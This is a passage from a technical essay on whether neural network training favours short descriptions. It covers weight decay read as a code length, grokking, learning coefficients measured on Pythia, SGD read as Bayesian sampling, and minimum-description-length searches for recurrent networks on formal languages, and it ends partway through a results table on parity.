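At prices below about 0.47, the learner may do worse than guessing. Overfitting can also be severe when errors are rare. At a price of 1, if a simple classifier has a 1% error rate, the learner's limiting error is only guaranteed to be at most about 5.4%. The ratio of these two errors grows without bound as the classifier's error rate, L\*, approaches zero. With no noise, the limiting error is zero at any fixed positive price, so exact tasks such as modular division don't have this problem.

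The 28% comes from classifiers that fit the training data by luck. Suppose there are 1,000 training labels and one good classifier, which is wrong on 10% of them. Naming it takes 3.3 bits and listing its 100 errors takes about 464, or about 467 in total. The code also contains infinitely many bad classifiers, each wrong on a random 25% of cases. Each has a 0.75^1,000 chance of getting all 1,000 labels right, so the learner can expect to find one that does among the first (4/3)^1,000. Stating that classifier's number in the code takes about 432 bits, and it has no errors to list. At a price of 1, the learner therefore chooses it for its shorter message and is wrong on 25% of cases instead of 10%.

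At a price of 2, the same lucky classifier has a total of about 864 bits, which is higher than the good one's total. Other classifiers that fit the training data partly by luck can still have a lower total than the good one, which is why the worst-case error is 17% rather than 10%. To remove the excess error, the price has to rise with the number of training items m, but more slowly than m/log m. Zhu and Srebro recommend a price of roughly √m. If the price rises above about 10m, the learner may pick a poor classifier just because its name is short.

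In this construction, the good classifier's errors are partly predictable, because each bad classifier carries some independent evidence about the label and a vote among many of them would almost always be right. If the errors are purely random, a price of 1 per bit eventually leads to the best classifier. But there is no general guarantee on how much data that takes, and the best bound Zhu and Srebro give for all codes at once is 2L\*(1 − L\*), or 18% in the example.

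The choice of code also matters. As the price approaches zero, the learner looks for the shortest perfect fit. With the worst possible code, its error rate can then approach 100%, but some codes are much safer. Harel and colleagues prove that the smallest binary network that fits the data has a limiting error of at most 28% with 10% noise, even if the noise depends on the inputs. Zhu and Srebro cite an earlier result with the same formula for the shortest computer program that fits the data perfectly.

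## Whether ordinary training charges for complexity indirectly

Ordinary gradient descent has no term for description length, but it may still favour networks that take fewer bits to describe. Most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Training also starts from random weights, and a function that many weight settings compute is probably easier to reach than one that few compute. Noise in the gradient may also move a network away from solutions that work only at exact weight values. Any of these could penalize complexity indirectly, though not necessarily the length of a program.

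### Weight decay as a code length

Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, as the section on two-part codes showed, a weight w takes w²/(2σ²) nats plus a constant. If the sender rounds each weight to a grid with spacing δ, the constant is ln(σ√(2π)/δ). Adding the data cost, which is n times the average loss L, gives a total of

nL + Σw²/(2σ²) + constant

Dividing by n turns this into the loss with weight decay, L + (γ/2)Σw², provided that γ = 1/(nσ²). With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01, σ is 0.1. Any amount of weight decay therefore matches a two-part code with the standard coefficient of 1 on the length of the model's description, for some choice of σ. With σ fixed at 1, the same run would correspond to a coefficient of 100. The match is exact only for plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimizer in the experiments below, rescales each weight's gradient but not the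 decay.

The constant includes the bits needed for precision, and it drops out of the gradient. With σ = 0.1 and a grid spacing of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 takes 8.7 bits, of which 0.7 come from its size. If the function needs that weight to five decimal places, it takes 15.3 bits, but the penalty still corresponds to only 0.7. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a simpler formula, in which the capacity of one weight is the logarithm of its range divided by its precision. Weight decay narrows the range, but a network can still store information in the later decimal places of its weights.

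The weight decay penalty also doesn't depend on patterns among the weights. A thousand weights that all equal 0.1 have the same penalty as a thousand weights of size 0.1 whose signs come from coin tosses, although the second set takes 1,000 more bits to describe.

However, a penalty on squared weights can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a hidden unit passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so that it multiplies a positive input by ab. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, but the sum of squared weights is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

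### Why weight decay can still favour a rule

Weight decay can still make a network replace a table of memorized answers with a general rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this effect to explain grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data.

Their explanation rests on logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible answer before converting them to probabilities. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss, because they raise the probability of the right answers. Producing larger logits usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If a rule can produce the same logits as a table from smaller weights, moving from the table to the rule lowers the objective. For example, if γ = 0.001 and the squared weights add up to 400 for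 the table and 100 for the rule, the switch lowers the penalty by 0.15.

Varma and colleagues call a mechanism more efficient if it needs a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) to produce a given logit. In their account, grokking happens when the general rule is more efficient than the memorized table but slower to learn. They checked this in a small simulation with two hard-coded lookup tables, one right on all inputs and one right only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When they made the general table less efficient than the other, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at equal speed, test loss fell immediately.

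The account also predicts that the table is more efficient than the rule when the dataset is below some critical size, because only the table needs more norm for each added example.

To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure tables, they trained on random labels. To measure rules, they selected runs in which more than 95% of the logit norm came from the known trigonometric algorithm for this task. The parameter norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size for the tables and stayed flat for the rules, though the results varied a lot between random seeds.

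They also took networks that had learned the rule and trained them further on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero, and the strength of weight decay barely changed that size. This is hard to explain if training never leaves a good solution once it has found one. Close to the critical size, some networks ended up with a mixture of the rule and memorized answers. At least 6 of 200 runs settled at intermediate test accuracy, as the researchers had thought possible.

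The critical size shows how much this penalty differs from program length. Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 examples. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` takes 9 characters, or 72 bits, and one answer from 0 to 112 takes 6.8 bits, so by program length the rule is shorter than the table once the table has 11 or more examples. The comparison is unfair because Python has modular arithmetic built in, but it illustrates how the two measures differ, since in a transformer the same rule incurs a far larger penalty relative to the table.

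Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and often much harder to produce, so Varma and colleagues conclude that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent also has some regularizing effect. Their theory also assumes that there are no intermediate solutions between the table and the rule. In realistic tasks, a network may have many partial heuristics with different efficiencies, and weight decay could lead it to use a set of those.

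### Measuring complexity during grokking

If weight decay or some other pressure leads a network to replace a memorized table with a rule, the network should become easier to compress. DeMoss and colleagues measured compressibility in networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of all problems as training data.

Compressing the weights directly with a file-compression program shows almost no change, because most of the digits come from the random starting values and the noise of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore looked for a coarser network with nearly the same loss. They replaced each weight matrix with one of lower rank (fewer independent directions) where this saved space, rounded the numbers, and compressed the result with bzip2. They then searched for the shortest file whose loss was within 1 of the original network's. The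 resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2 alone.

The measured complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. In networks without regularization, it rose and stayed high, and those networks never generalized within the training time.

This supports the idea that generalization and compression go together here, but it is weaker evidence about weight decay. The rise and fall is clearest in runs with a stronger regularizer, which combined weight decay with noise on the weights and a penalty on the effective rank of the matrices. This regularizer encourages low rank and tolerance for coarse precision, both of which the compression method exploits, so the fall is partly a direct effect of the regularizer. In networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone, a simpler measure that only rounded the weights did not show the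 pattern. The tolerance of 1 is also generous, since guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.7 nats.

The compressed networks were also far longer than a short program. None was short enough to give a useful guarantee about its error on new problems, even after it had learned a rule that generalized perfectly.

### Volume as a code length

Weight decay can't explain everything, since networks sometimes generalize without it. Another candidate is the amount of weight space that computes a given function. Suppose sender and receiver agree on a way of drawing weights at random, and a function f comes out with probability P(f). A code can then describe f in

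−log2 P(f) bits

A function therefore takes fewer bits when more weight settings compute it. This code describes the function without specifying which of those weight settings the sender has, so it avoids the extra bits that bits-back coding was designed to recover.

For functions with continuous outputs, hardly any two weight settings agree exactly, so we need a tolerance. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the trained network. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as

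V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

so −log2 V(ε) is λ log2(1/ε) plus a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is not the price per bit, for which earlier sections used the same letter. The price is a number someone puts into an objective, whereas the learning coefficient is a property of the loss around a particular weight setting. From here on, λ means only the learning coefficient.

With two weights, the coefficient depends on how the loss rises around the best setting:

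| Loss above the minimum | Learning coefficient λ | Extra bits when the tolerance shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 6.6 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 3.3 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 1/4 | 1.7 |

In the first case, λ is half the number of weights, as in every regular model. It is smaller when some weights have no effect, or have an effect that grows very slowly at first.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this number to two-part codes. With n data points, there is no benefit in describing the network more finely than a loss tolerance of about 1/n, because the data cannot distinguish such small differences. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume formula gives a description length of about λ log n. They prove that there is a two-part code whose redundancy, the excess over a code based on the true distribution, is

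λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m, the multiplicity, comes from the logarithmic factor left out above. For a regular model with k weights, λ = k/2 and m = 1, which gives back the classical (k/2) log n.

In their code, the sender and receiver share a finite list of distributions, fine enough that every distribution the network can express is close to one on the list. Entries that take up more volume get shorter codewords. The proof assumes independent data points and a network that can express the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the first assumption a severe weakness for language, though treating separate chunks of training text as data points makes it more reasonable. Nobody could write the list down for a real transformer, so the theorem gives the length of such a message but not a practical way to send it.

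### Tests on Pythia

If a larger λ means a smaller region of acceptable weights, a network with a larger λ should tolerate less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded all the weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by letting the weights drift from their trained values in small noisy steps and measuring how much the average loss rose.

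Over a large range of checkpoints, the two measurements fell close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98. Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed finer rounding.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Both quantities rise steadily during training, as any two strongly correlated quantities might, so a strong correlation is expected. The linear fits also leave out some checkpoints. The theory predicts a straight line in the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of rounding levels, but the paper describes the line in bits in one place and in levels in another. Over a narrow range, a line in bits is hard to tell apart from a line in levels.

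The estimates of λ are also implausibly low in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds, even for networks with billions of parameters. A λ of 500 and a hundred billion data points would give a leading term of about 18,000 bits, whereas Qiu and colleagues' valid code for compute-optimal language models took about 1 bit per parameter, which would be billions of bits for networks of that size. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on the estimator's settings. They use the estimates only to compare checkpoints of the same model, which seems reasonable.

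The direction of the change may matter more here. The Pythia models became harder to compress as training went on, whereas the networks that grokked became easier to compress once they generalized, so falling complexity is not a general feature of training. The increase in Pythia doesn't rule out a penalty on volume, because a learner under such a penalty will accept more complexity if it lowers the loss enough. With a million data points, raising λ by 100 adds about 1,380 nats to the description, which an average improvement of 0.0014 nats per item is enough to offset.

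### Are random networks biased towards simple functions?

A volume code gives short descriptions to the functions that random weights tend to produce, which are simple for many common architectures. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) summarizes a proof for the smallest case, a single unit with no bias term whose output is 0 or 1. With random weights, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. A unit with seven binary inputs has 128 input patterns, so it outputs 0 for all of them with a probability of about 1/128. Choosing each output by coin toss would give the same result with probability 2^−128. The constant function therefore takes about 7 bits under the volume code and 128 bits under a code that lists the outputs.

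For larger networks, under a general bound from algorithmic information theory, functions with high Kolmogorov complexity must have low probability if the map from weights to functions is biased at all. The bound doesn't imply such a bias, since a uniform distribution over functions would also satisfy it. Experiments on small networks and approximations for larger ones show a strong bias, but it fades in deep networks with tanh or erf activations when the variance of the random weights is large enough. The bias therefore depends on the architecture and the initial weights, although people rarely train networks with the settings that weaken it.

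A bias towards simple functions helps only if the data come from functions that are simple in the same sense. Louis stresses this condition and cites work suggesting that common image datasets meet it.

### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

This bias in random draws matters only if training preserves it. One procedure that does preserve it is to draw weights at random repeatedly and keep only the draws that fit the training data, which amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Among functions that fit, each extra bit of code length halves a function's chance of being drawn. This acts like a penalty on description length, even though the objective contains no such penalty. Harel and colleagues' theorem about randomly chosen perfect fits concerns this kind of procedure.

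In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the Bayesian posterior over functions with the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a new random start, until each one made no errors on the training set. They counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to every item in a test set. They estimated the posterior probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe the behaviour of very wide networks with random weights.

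The two sets of probabilities agreed well across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on several datasets of images, film reviews and radar signals. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the map from weights to functions is the main source of the bias towards good solutions, and that the optimizer has only a secondary effect. Changing the batch size or optimizer shifted the probabilities slightly but measurably.

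Generalization bounds offer indirect support. For weights drawn from the posterior, the error is roughly at most −ln P(S)/m, where P(S) is the chance that random weights fit all m training items. If that chance were 2^−1,000 with 10,000 items, the bound would be about 7%. The proof does not cover SGD, but Louis reports that the bound predicted the errors of ordinary trained networks fairly well on standard image datasets. That would be surprising if SGD found very different functions from those drawn from the posterior.

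These results support the hypothesis, but the tasks were small binary classification problems, and the reference probabilities were approximations. Agreement on the functions that SGD finds also gives little information about a simple function that it never finds.

### Noise and flat minima

Gradient noise provides a possible reason for SGD to act like a sampler. Physicists describe a particle in a noisy environment with the Langevin equation, in which the noise corresponds to a temperature T. After a long time, the chance of finding the particle at weights w is proportional to e^(−nL(w)/T). A region with volume V and roughly constant loss L then has a total probability proportional to V · e^(−nL/T), so the most probable region is the one with the lowest

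nL + T(−ln V)

The temperature is therefore a price on the volume code length. At T = 1 the process samples from the Bayesian posterior and charges the standard price, and at zero temperature there is no charge. (This treats all weight settings as equally likely beforehand.)

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would follow this equation if its noise had the same strength everywhere and in all directions. The temperature would be proportional to the noise scale, which rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. Real networks don't meet this condition. When a network fits its training items almost perfectly, the gradient for each item is close to zero, and so is the noise. The complexity penalty is therefore weakest when a table and a rule both fit the data, which is when the choice between them would depend on it.

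*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the bouncing approximates the posterior. Traditional SGD instead shrinks the step size over time. The analysis also covers only movement around one optimum, so we can't infer from it whether training would cross from a table to a distant rule.

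The older argument about flat minima is a local version of the same idea. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. The weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so they take fewer bits to describe, and many studies have linked flat minima to better generalization. Smaller batches tend to produce flatter minima and better test results, but Louis notes that the gain is at most about 5% and can disappear when the learning rate changes along with the batch size.

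Flatness is also a poor measure of a function's complexity. Suppose the earlier hidden unit, which multiplies positive inputs by ab, has a loss of (ab − 1)², which is minimized whenever ab = 1. The largest curvature at these minima is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both points give the same function, but the second is about fifty times sharper. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both, which is one reason to prefer it to curvature.

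### A compression account of simplicity bias

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, March 2026) examines whether trained networks choose features as an ideal two-part code would, without addressing the mechanism. It uses the amount of training data to predict which features a network will use. For N labels, the code length for a feature is a fixed number of bits to describe the model plus N times the average loss. The network should use a simple but unreliable feature when N is small, and switch to a more complex, more accurate one when the lower loss has saved enough bits to offset the longer model description.

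They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's shape predicted the label perfectly, and colour also predicted it, with 75% accuracy in the main example. A predictor that is right 75% of the time still leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode. If, for illustration, learning the shapes took 1,000 more bits than learning the colours, the switch from colour to shape should come at about 1,230 images.

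In the other set, noise limited predictions from shape to about 85% accuracy. Each image also had a pattern of 32 pixels down its right edge. A network could work out the label exactly by memorizing which of two environments each pattern belonged to and combining that with the colour. The number of patterns determined how much the network had to memorize to do this.

Networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points. With more patterns to memorize, both the predicted and observed switches from shapes to patterns came later. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

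Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the delay. The networks had about 850,000 parameters, which at 2 bits each could store 1.7 million bits. A list of 100 patterns and their environments takes about 3,300 bits. So something other than limited capacity favored some solutions over others.

But the model cost in this study is the area under an online loss curve, computed by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time. It measures how many examples the network needs to learn a feature, not how short a program for that feature would be. The study therefore found that when several features are available, the network takes longer to favor those that take longer to learn alone. This result wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish that the final weights have a short description. The networks were also trained with a small amount of weight decay and early stopping, so we can't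 tell from this experiment where the preference came from.

### Short programs that are complex for a network

The strength of each indirect penalty depends on choices unrelated to program length. For weight decay, it depends on the coefficient and on how large the weights must be to give confident answers. For volume, it depends on the architecture, the distribution of initial weights and how closely training resembles sampling. For noise, it depends on the step size, the batch size and how well the network fits the data, since a good fit can remove most of the noise.

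In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss how far volume in weight space can stand in for program length. Lucius argues informally that simple functions have exponentially more equivalent weight settings, just as simple computations have exponentially more equivalent programs. Training would then roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction whose prior gives shorter programs more weight. Dmitry objects that SGD doesn't sample from that prior, because it can only reach solutions through small successive improvements. Lucius agrees and describes his version as a deliberately simplified story.

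Their example is parity. Suppose an input has 100 binary digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of digits in some hidden subset are 1s. Naming the subset takes only 100 bits, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to find it by solving linear equations. But a guess that is wrong about just one digit does no better than a coin toss, so the loss gives almost no indication of which guesses are close, and gradient descent has no practical way to reach this short solution.

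Volume may rank functions differently from program length, even among functions that training can reach. An ordinary transformer needs ten copies of a step that it repeats ten times, as with the unrolled loops described earlier. If random weights carry out the step with probability 2^−1,000, they will produce all ten copies with a probability of about 2^−10,000. The volume code then takes about 10,000 bits for a procedure that a program could express in little more than 1,000. Weight decay also penalizes all ten copies. In a looped transformer that computes the same function, the code length and the weight decay penalty both fall to about a tenth.

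## Experiments that put a cap or a price on network size

Experimenters can favour short descriptions without relying on weight decay or noise, either by adding the description length to the objective or by rejecting every network above a set length. Researchers have mostly tried this on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string with some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab and aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After the first b, only a network that has counted the a's can predict where the string ends.

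Such languages make good tests because researchers know the compact algorithm in advance and can calculate the lowest possible loss.

### Finding a counter

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for small recurrent networks, which carry values over from one symbol to the next. They minimized the length of a two-part code, with the standard penalty of 1 per bit. The code describes the whole network: its units, their activation functions, the connections and the weights. It encodes each weight as a fraction of two whole numbers, using 2k + 1 bits for a whole number with k binary digits. A weight of 0.5 (1/2) takes 9 bits including its sign, and a weight of 0.4817 (4,817/10,000) takes 57, although weight decay penalizes the two almost equally.

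As with rounded weights, this code length gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. At each step, the algorithm picks two networks at random from a population, compares their scores, and replaces the worse one with a randomly changed copy of the better one. The change may add or remove a unit or a connection, alter a weight, or switch an activation function.

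For aⁿbⁿ, they ran the search with five objectives, starting from random networks each time. L1 penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and L2 penalizes their squares, as in weight decay. Losses are in bits per symbol.

| Objective | Loss on training strings | Loss on longer strings | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter cost alone | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Data cost alone | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
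| Data cost + L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| Data cost + L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Data cost + parameter cost | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

Only the network in the last row reached the best possible loss on longer strings. Its one hidden unit counts up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The network is so small that the researchers could prove its predictions right for every n, to within a negligible error. So a penalty per bit can lead a search from random networks to a compact algorithm, at least for a very simple rule.

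Ordinary training might miss the counter because gradient descent searches badly, or because a different solution scores better on its objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, examined this with the LSTM, an older standard type of recurrent network. They set one LSTM's weights by hand so that it counts exactly, then trained 3,360 others of the same size with different settings. The best trained network handled strings up to n = 72 and failed at 73.

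The hand-built network had the lowest two-part description length of the networks explored in the region around it. Under L1 or L2, nearby networks had better scores but worse test accuracy. Exact counting needs large weights to hold the LSTM's gates fully open or shut, and many of the hand-built weights are 127. Encoded as a fraction, 127 takes 19 bits, whereas a typical trained weight such as 0.537 takes 43. L2 instead penalizes 127 far more than 0.537. However, the L1 and L2 coefficients were all at least 0.1, which made the penalties far larger than the loss, so the comparison provides little evidence about the mild weight decay used in most training runs.

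### A ceiling at three times the correct length

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used the same kind of code and search on six languages. Besides testing L1, L2 and an explicit parameter cost, they ran searches that minimized only the data cost but capped the network's description length at three times that of a correct network. The cap was meant to stop networks from growing until they overloaded the search, and they call it a charitable extra level of regularization. It is also an unusually clean test of a capacity limit, because it counts bits rather than weights.

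A correct network needs one counter for aⁿbⁿ or matched parentheses (Dyck-1), and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Dyck-2 mixes parentheses and brackets, so the network has to remember the order in which the unclosed ones were opened. This takes a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Arithmetic consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and also needs a stack. Toy-English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep", with relative clauses that can nest.

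For each language, the researchers added a network whose predicted probabilities all matched the grammar's to a starting population of random networks. The search therefore did not have to discover the rule, and the experiment tested whether the search would keep it under each objective.

The results below come from searches that could change both the connections and the weights. The gap is the percentage by which the average code length of the test strings exceeds the shortest possible. An asterisk marks a gap that was infinite before an adjustment.

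| Language | Correct network (bits) | Selected under the ceiling (bits) | Gap, ceiling | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, explicit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 430 | 13.0* | 0.2* | 11.4* | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 736 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 353 | 15.1* | 7.5* | 10.7* | 0.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 1,757 | 12.5* | 16.1* | 21.3* | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 3,004 | 7.0* | 1.0* | 1.4* | −0.4 |
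| Toy-English | 870 | 2,625 | 39.4* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 2.0* |

Every network selected under the length limit reached it, at about three times the length of the correct network. Some exceeded the limit by up to 4%, which the paper does not explain. The correct network was in the population, but longer networks replaced it because they fitted the training strings better. They did so by fitting chance patterns in the sample, and they did worse on the test strings.

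A loose limit should behave this way if extra bits can still fit noise. For aⁿbⁿ, 291 additional bits of network shortened the encoded training data by only 44 bits, or 0.15 bits per added bit. Across the six languages, the reduction ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 bits per added bit. A penalty of 0.2 per bit of network would therefore have ranked each correct network above the one selected under the limit.

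Abudy and colleagues tried no other ceiling. A ceiling close to the correct network's length would have left much less room to encode chance patterns in the sample, so their result applies to ceilings well above that length. Their published settings also list only one random seed, so we can't tell how much the gaps vary between runs. The ceiling searches for Dyck-2 and Arithmetic stopped early at the 48-hour time limit.

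The explicit description-length penalty also had an advantage on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, because earlier searches with the same kind of objective had produced the correct networks for these languages. Unsurprisingly, it left the lengths of those networks unchanged. The other three languages are a harder test because people had built their networks by hand without particularly trying to keep them short. For these, the penalty shortened the descriptions by 44% to 55% and kept the test gap at 2% or less.

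### How much the percentages mean

These networks can give a symbol a probability of exactly zero. If that symbol then occurs, encoding it takes infinitely many bits. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10^−10, so encoding such a symbol takes 33 bits. With 10^−5, it would have taken about 17 bits, and the part of each gap that comes from these errors would have been half as large.

Five of the six networks selected under the size cap made at least one such error on the test strings, as did the Toy-English network selected with the explicit penalty. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the differences between them.

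The test also gives long strings very little weight, because it averages over strings according to their true probability. Only about one aⁿbⁿ string in 2,600 has more than 22 a's, and a network that gave zero probability to one symbol in every such string would have a gap of only 0.4%. For the two Dyck languages, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. So a gap near zero does not show that a network follows the rule at every length, which the proofs did show for the earlier networks.

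The gap can be negative, as it is for Arithmetic, because the test set is finite. A network can score better than the true grammar on strings of up to 40 symbols by giving too little probability to longer ones.

### When only the weights can change

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network whose connections stay fixed. To match this, Abudy and colleagues repeated the searches with populations made up entirely of copies of the correct network, and allowed changes only to weights and biases. These are the test gaps in percent:

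| Language | Ceiling | L1 | L2 | Explicit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 19.5* | 2.8* | 11.2* | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | 21.3* | 0.4* | 5.1* | 0.1 |
| Toy-English | 38.4* | 12.7* | 39.3* | 0.8 |

The damage under the size limit almost disappeared on the three counting languages, got worse on Dyck-2 and Arithmetic, and hardly changed on Toy-English. The selected networks again ended at or near the limit (the one for aⁿbⁿ used 92% of it), so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

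The effect of a limit evidently depends on how the architecture can use the extra bits. A network with fixed connections can fill its allowance only by using longer or larger fractions as weights. In the small counting networks, the extra digits seem to have changed the probabilities slightly and left the counters working. In the most extreme case, the aⁿbⁿcⁿ network, the sum of squared weights rose from 16 to about 246,000, yet the test gap was only 0.1%. The larger networks had more weights that could disrupt the computation, and every large gap in the table includes zero-probability errors.

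Fixing the number of weights doesn't by itself stop a network from memorizing. Abudy and colleagues point out that a single weight could in principle contain an entire corpus, written as a long string of digits. The LSTM paper by Lan and colleagues gives a suitable formula. A string of bits w₁, w₂, … becomes the number

Σ (2wᵢ + 1)/4^i

so that 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. The number stays below 1 however long the string is, and so does its square, so an L2 penalty hardly registers the stored text. In the fraction code, every further bit of text adds about 8 bits to the weight's description. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient methods would most probably never reach such a weight, and a 16-bit weight has no room for a corpus anyway.

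### Gradient descent from correct weights

A genetic algorithm may exploit a flawed objective more thoroughly than gradient descent would. Abudy and colleagues therefore also trained correct networks by gradient descent, using an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. They could do this for only three languages, because the other correct networks contain operations, such as rounding down, that have no usable gradient.

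| Language | Test gap at the start | After training, no penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

All nine runs moved away from the correct weights, and the description of the weights became 20 to 35 times longer. The paper concludes that the correct solutions are not even local minima of these objectives.

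The runs without a penalty did little harm, however. Some drift is inevitable because a finite sample never matches the grammar's proportions exactly, so the probabilities that minimize training loss differ slightly from the true ones. Description length also grew partly because of how fractions are encoded. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.5003 lengthens its code from 9 bits to more than 50 but barely changes the predictions.

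The larger gaps with L1 and L2 don't look like overfitting either, because the fit to the training strings got worse in five of those six runs and improved by less than a bit in the sixth. The penalties seem to have shrunk weights that the solution needed. The only coefficient tried was 1. A weaker penalty might have done less damage, but it would not have made the correct network a minimum.

### When the shortest message drops the exact rule

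An explicit size penalty can also remove part of a correct algorithm. When connections could change on Dyck-2, the penalty replaced the 579-bit network with one of 327 bits. The shorter network needed 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total description length was 243 bits lower, but its predictions on test strings were 2% worse than the best possible.

No other price would have rescued the exact network on this dataset. Its total is lower than that of the 327-bit network only at prices below about 0.035 per bit, and at those prices the 1,757-bit network from the ceiling search has a lower total than either. The exact network lies above the line between the other two on a graph of data cost against parameter cost, just as the heuristics did in the earlier multiplication example. The weight-only search found an equally accurate version of 490 bits, but that lies above the line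 too. (A much shorter exact network may exist, in which case some price would select it.)

If the saving per string stayed the same, the 490-bit version would have the shorter total after roughly 9,000 strings; the experiment used 500. In 2021, Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 Dyck-2 strings so that a longer network could save more bits on the data than it added in its own description. Their search, which started from random networks, ended with a total of 148,497 bits. It did not find the exact algorithm, even though a stack network they had designed by hand had a shorter total of 147,804 bits. They suggest that a stack may be useful only once it is complete, so the search moves away from partial versions.

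### Can gradient descent find the short network?

Genetic search takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Each search by Abudy and colleagues ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days to produce networks that take at most a few thousand bits to describe. They did not test transformers. For larger networks, researchers need a penalty on parameters that gradient descent can reduce.

Shaw and colleagues built a description-length penalty for transformers, based on Hinton and van Camp's method of adding noise to weights. Groups of weights share a prior that is a mixture of several Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian, and training adjusts the mixture along with the weights. If all the weights in a group lie very close to a few values, describing each weight takes little more information than specifying which value it is near.

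The researchers also tested the objective on parity, this time over a whole binary string instead of a hidden subset. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits. They also set one transformer's weights by hand so that each layer processed one digit and flipped a running answer if that digit was 1.

| Starting weights | Training | Parameter cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
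|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | data cost only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | both costs, Adam | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
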